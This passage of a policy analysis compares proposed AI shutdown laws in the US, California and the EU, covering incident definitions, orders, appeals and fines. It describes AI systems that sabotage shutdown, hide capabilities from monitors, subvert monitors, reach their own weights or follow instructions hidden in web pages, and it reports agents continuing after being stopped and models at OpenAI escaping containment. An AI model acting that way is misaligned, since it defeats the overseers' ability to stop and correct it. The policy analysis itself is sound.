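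The graduated steps are softer than the bill's title suggests. DHS must *consider* requiring a framework of measures matched to the severity and immediacy of a risk, but it could decide against one. The listed measures are:

- slowing inference, or cutting users' access or computing power
- disabling or restricting one of the system's capabilities
- suspending the system
- shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version

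The last item is unusual and sensible because it takes into account the people who depend on a model. DHS must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill requires a company to "maintain a technical capability" but not to test it. No provision requires drills, outside verification or a maximum stopping time. DHS would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. US brokers, by comparison, must review their trading controls every year and have their chief executive certify them.

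Another clause makes this worse by exempting violations that result from a technical defect, if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a reporting form that fails to send. Read literally, though, it also excuses a company whose switch failed when DHS ordered a shutdown, as long as the company repaired it within 30 days. A company would therefore have little legal reason to look for faults before an emergency exposed them.

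### What counts as an incident

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident. The first is sabotaging or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut the system down. The wording doesn't specify who interferes, so it would apparently cover an employee who blocked the instruction as well as a model that did. The second is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. The third is the system concealing its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.

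The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor, and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights.

These thresholds are badly matched. Ten deaths is a disaster, but an agent that follows an instruction hidden in a web page while booking a hotel is also pursuing a goal its operator didn't intend. The first category has a similar problem if it applies to single agents. Suppose a company's customers stop a million agent runs a day and 1% of the agents keep working, a rate within the range Biyani and colleagues measured for current models. The company would have 10,000 possible incidents to report every day.

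DHS could not read that many reports, and companies would probably respond by interpreting the definition narrowly. A better rule would require companies to report escapes, tampering with monitors and serious harm immediately, and to submit a periodic count of everything else.

### The order, the appeal and the fines

Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a covered incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom has a veto. The Homeland Security Secretary can then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a full shutdown. Evidence that an incident is likely is enough for the optional graduated framework, but not for an order. For example, the emergency power would not apply if testers found that a model could disable its own monitors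 but it had not yet done so in real use.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of its activity), warn operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. DHS must then check this through an audit, telemetry or an inspection, and report the incident and its order to Congress. Preserving the weights keeps the evidence and allows a restart, but somebody could still steal them, so the company has to guard the files as closely as before.

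| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The company reports an incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| DHS decides whether to order a stop | None |
| The company complies and confirms | "As soon as practicable" |
| The company asks DHS to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| DHS answers | 5 days after the request; silence means refusal |
| The company petitions the federal appeals court in Washington | 60 days after the order |
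| The order ends | None |

The order stays in force while DHS reconsiders it. This is the right default for a safety stop, because suspending the order during an appeal would let a dangerous system run for another week. The last row of the table is harder to defend. An engineer who designs a latch also decides who may reset it and what they must check first, but the bill sets no expiry date or test for restarting, and it doesn't require DHS to review an order that nobody has appealed.

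After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, fines can reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $20 million is about two weeks' income from the technology. For one that earns $50 billion a year, it is about 15% of one day's income, so defying the order could cost less than obeying it. DHS's stronger threat is to refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for relief.

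Non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. This exemption would protect details an attacker could use, but it would leave Congress as the main outside check on whether an order was justified.

### Where the federal bills stand

At the end of November 2026, the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had elected Lieu caucus chair on November 18, for a term starting in January, when the party gains control of the House. Lieu still wanted the bill passed before then, telling Bloomberg Government that "it can be done in a lame duck session." Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) names two advocacy groups that support the bill, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI.

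Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. According to Mark (2026), in *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*, it would require developers of advanced models sold in the United States to build in an emergency stop, but the companies would decide when to use it and the government could not order them to. Representative Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name on September 24. According to his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, it too would require developers to install an emergency kill switch.

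Kennedy tried to pass the Senate bill on September 16 by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes Paul as calling it "crazy to get on the floor one day and regulate an entire industry" without hearing from the people in it. One senator's objection is not evidence of how the full Senate would vote, but Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for acting on AI.

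*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another draft, from September, that bears on shutdowns indirectly. It would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Blocking a model before release is easier than stopping one in use, because no customers depend on it yet, but a block doesn't help with faults that appear after release.

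As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on overseeing advanced AI, would bar states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A summary that one of its sponsors released on November 19 instead describes keeping state laws that offer more protection. Representative Ted Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. The outcome matters most to California, which has gone further than Congress in regulating AI.

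### California's path from SB 1047

In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that did not become law. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training, according to the California Legislature's digest. A full shutdown meant ending the training and operation of the model and of any modified versions under the developer's control. Developers would therefore not have been responsible for shutting down copies that they had published and could no longer reach.

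Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face all criticised the bill, with complaints that its requirements were technically infeasible. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting mainly that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of their use, and so could miss smaller specialised models that were just as dangerous. The same objection applies to Lieu and Moran's bill, which also sets its threshold at $100 million of computing, although DHS could adjust it every year.

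California then dropped the idea for a time. An expert report that the state published in June 2025 left out a kill switch. SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, relied instead on published safety plans, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days.

The question of a shutdown duty returned on September 18, 2026, when Newsom signed an executive order. *Newsom Orders Formation of State AI Panel to Study 'Kill Switch' Options* (Ruskin, 2026) describes the order as focusing on two existing laws and calling for a panel of experts. The two laws concern the independent bodies and auditors that assess AI systems. The order did not itself create a power to shut anything down. On September 23, Newsom announced Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich as the panel's four members. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report after consulting them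 and the Office of Emergency Services.

The recommendations appeared on November 18. According to the governor's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) adds that the report describes several layers of intervention rather than a simple on-off switch. Companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours, while the limit for imminent catastrophic risks would stay at 24 hours.

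California could step in when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story published by Lost Coast Outpost. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut them down, which Lieu and Moran's bill doesn't require.

The value of a demonstration depends on who judges it. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to maintain good relations with the AI companies because they want to keep working with them. The panel therefore recommended that California license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose.

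None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with them quickly to enact "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". The California Legislative Analyst's Office also lists a proposed ballot initiative that would let a new commission issue emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophic harm.

### The European stop button and the British refusal

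Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a safe halt with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The category includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of regulated products. The person who stops the system works for the organisation using it, and no official has to be involved.

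This rule is closer to a factory's emergency stop than to the American bills. It covers problems such as a hiring tool that starts rejecting every applicant, and it allows for cases where switching a system off isn't safe. It does little about a general-purpose model that breaks out of its developer's test environment. The rule hasn't taken effect yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

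Article 93, a less noticed provision, gives the EU something closer to a public off switch. The European Commission can request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. This is a regulatory procedure that leaves room for the provider to offer commitments first, so it would be slow for an emergency.

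The UK government refused to adopt a kill switch in September 2026. A British order could have cut off users in Britain, but stopping an American developer's model on servers in the United States would have required the cooperation of the company or the US government.

### The June 2026 order

The US government has already shown it can take a model down without these bills. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, reportedly giving the company less than 90 minutes to act. The models stayed offline everywhere for 18 days.

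The focus on foreign nationals suggests that the government relied on export-control law, which treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. If it did, it used a law meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals to decide whether anyone could have access. That law has no test for whether a model is malfunctioning and no steps between allowing and denying access. It also exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of agency action.

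Lieu cited the White House's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as a reason for the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the government "clear authority and process". On the facts both sides reported, the bill would not have allowed the June order, because a way of bypassing a model's safeguards becomes a covered incident only when the system does something on the bill's list. DHS would also have had to explain its determination to Congress and answer an appeal within days.

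However, the bill does not rule out other routes to a shutdown. An administration that found its conditions inconvenient could still use export controls. If the purpose is to replace improvised orders with a fair process, Congress would need to add a requirement that emergency shutdowns for safety reasons follow that process. The government would then lose a flexible tool for unforeseen cases.

### Company discretion or public authority

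One argument for leaving shutdown decisions to companies is that the developer knows more about its system than an outsider does. It has the logs, knows which jobs are running, and can suspend one account where an outsider might take down a whole service. It can also act within seconds. Another argument is that a government with the power to order shutdowns could use it against a company it disliked, a worry that is no longer hypothetical after June. Kennedy's bill tries to secure the shutdown equipment without giving the government that power.

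Supporters of public authority reply that companies have a financial incentive to stop too late. They can also point out that OpenAI continued its hacking test after two early warnings. An official who could demand an explanation might have insisted on knowing the cause before the test continued. Parag Amin, a lawyer quoted by Newsweek, compares a required kill switch to a required fire extinguisher. The comparison supports requiring the equipment, as both federal bills would, but it doesn't settle who should be able to order its use.

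California's recommendation is the best compromise among the existing proposals. The company acts first because it has better information, and the state steps in if the company refuses. This reduces the opportunity for abuse, because an official has to show both a danger and a refusal. But refusal is hard to define. A company that is still investigating has not refused, and OpenAI investigated for more than five hours on July 19. The law could set a deadline for the company to either contain the system or explain to the state why containment is unnecessary, and treat silence as refusal.

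### Infrastructure, foreign users and open weights

Hospitals, banks and power companies may use a model that is dangerous enough to stop. An order to end all access would cut them off at the same moment as the agent that caused the problem. The bill addresses this by requiring DHS to weigh the risk to infrastructure when it writes the rules, and by requiring companies to be able to suspend a single account. But the warning to users goes out only after the order, and a hospital can't arrange a substitute in 90 minutes if it has never practised.

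Users of a model that critical infrastructure depends on need a fallback whether or not the law allows a shutdown, because the model can fail through a crash or a cyberattack. Opponents can fairly object that a government power to switch the model off adds another way for infrastructure to fail, but requiring critical operators to keep and test a fallback would make a shutdown order less harmful. It would also make officials more willing to issue one, which critics of the power may not consider an advantage.

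The law reaches too far in one respect, because an order to an American company can cut off its customers everywhere, as the June order did. According to Politico, Reuters reported on July 22 that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. The next day, Lieu and Moran introduced a bill with "kill switch" in its title. The law also doesn't reach far enough, because a foreign ministry or bank that fears being cut off may choose a model that Washington can't stop.

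Some of those models have open weights. A developer that only publishes the weights for download doesn't clearly offer a hosted service, and may earn far less than $500 million from the model. Large companies that host the model for paying customers could be covered, but small hosts would not be. Nobody could order a shutdown of private machines whose owners are unknown. A foreign developer might meet the definition and still ignore a fine if it had no assets in the United States.

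Critics correctly conclude that the bill would burden the companies that are easiest to supervise and leave the rest alone. This objection is weaker than it sounds because the systems that escaped or resisted containment at OpenAI in 2026 were advanced models on known servers under one company's control, where a shutdown order can work. The objection will grow stronger as openly available models catch up.

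### Whether officials can decide in time

Under the bill, an order to OpenAI in July would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face. The attack ended on July 13, but the alert that led OpenAI to stop its tests came on July 19. If OpenAI's 15 days to report had started then, its report could have reached DHS on August 3, three weeks after the attack ended. California's proposed 48-hour deadline would have moved the report up to July 21, eight days after the attack.

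Faster reporting helps only after somebody has noticed the problem. Officials then have to understand the report, consult two other departments and choose a proportionate measure, and the people concerned may be asleep. DHS could shorten this process by agreeing on triggers and responses with each company in advance and keeping technically trained staff on call, but the whole sequence would probably still take at least several hours.

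A government order to shut down an AI system can still help when an emergency lasts for days, when several companies have to act together, or when a company won't stop. To help in the first hour, the law has to require companies to have a working switch beforehand. California's demand for a demonstration is more useful here than the federal bill's $20 million fine, because it could expose a broken switch before anyone needs it.
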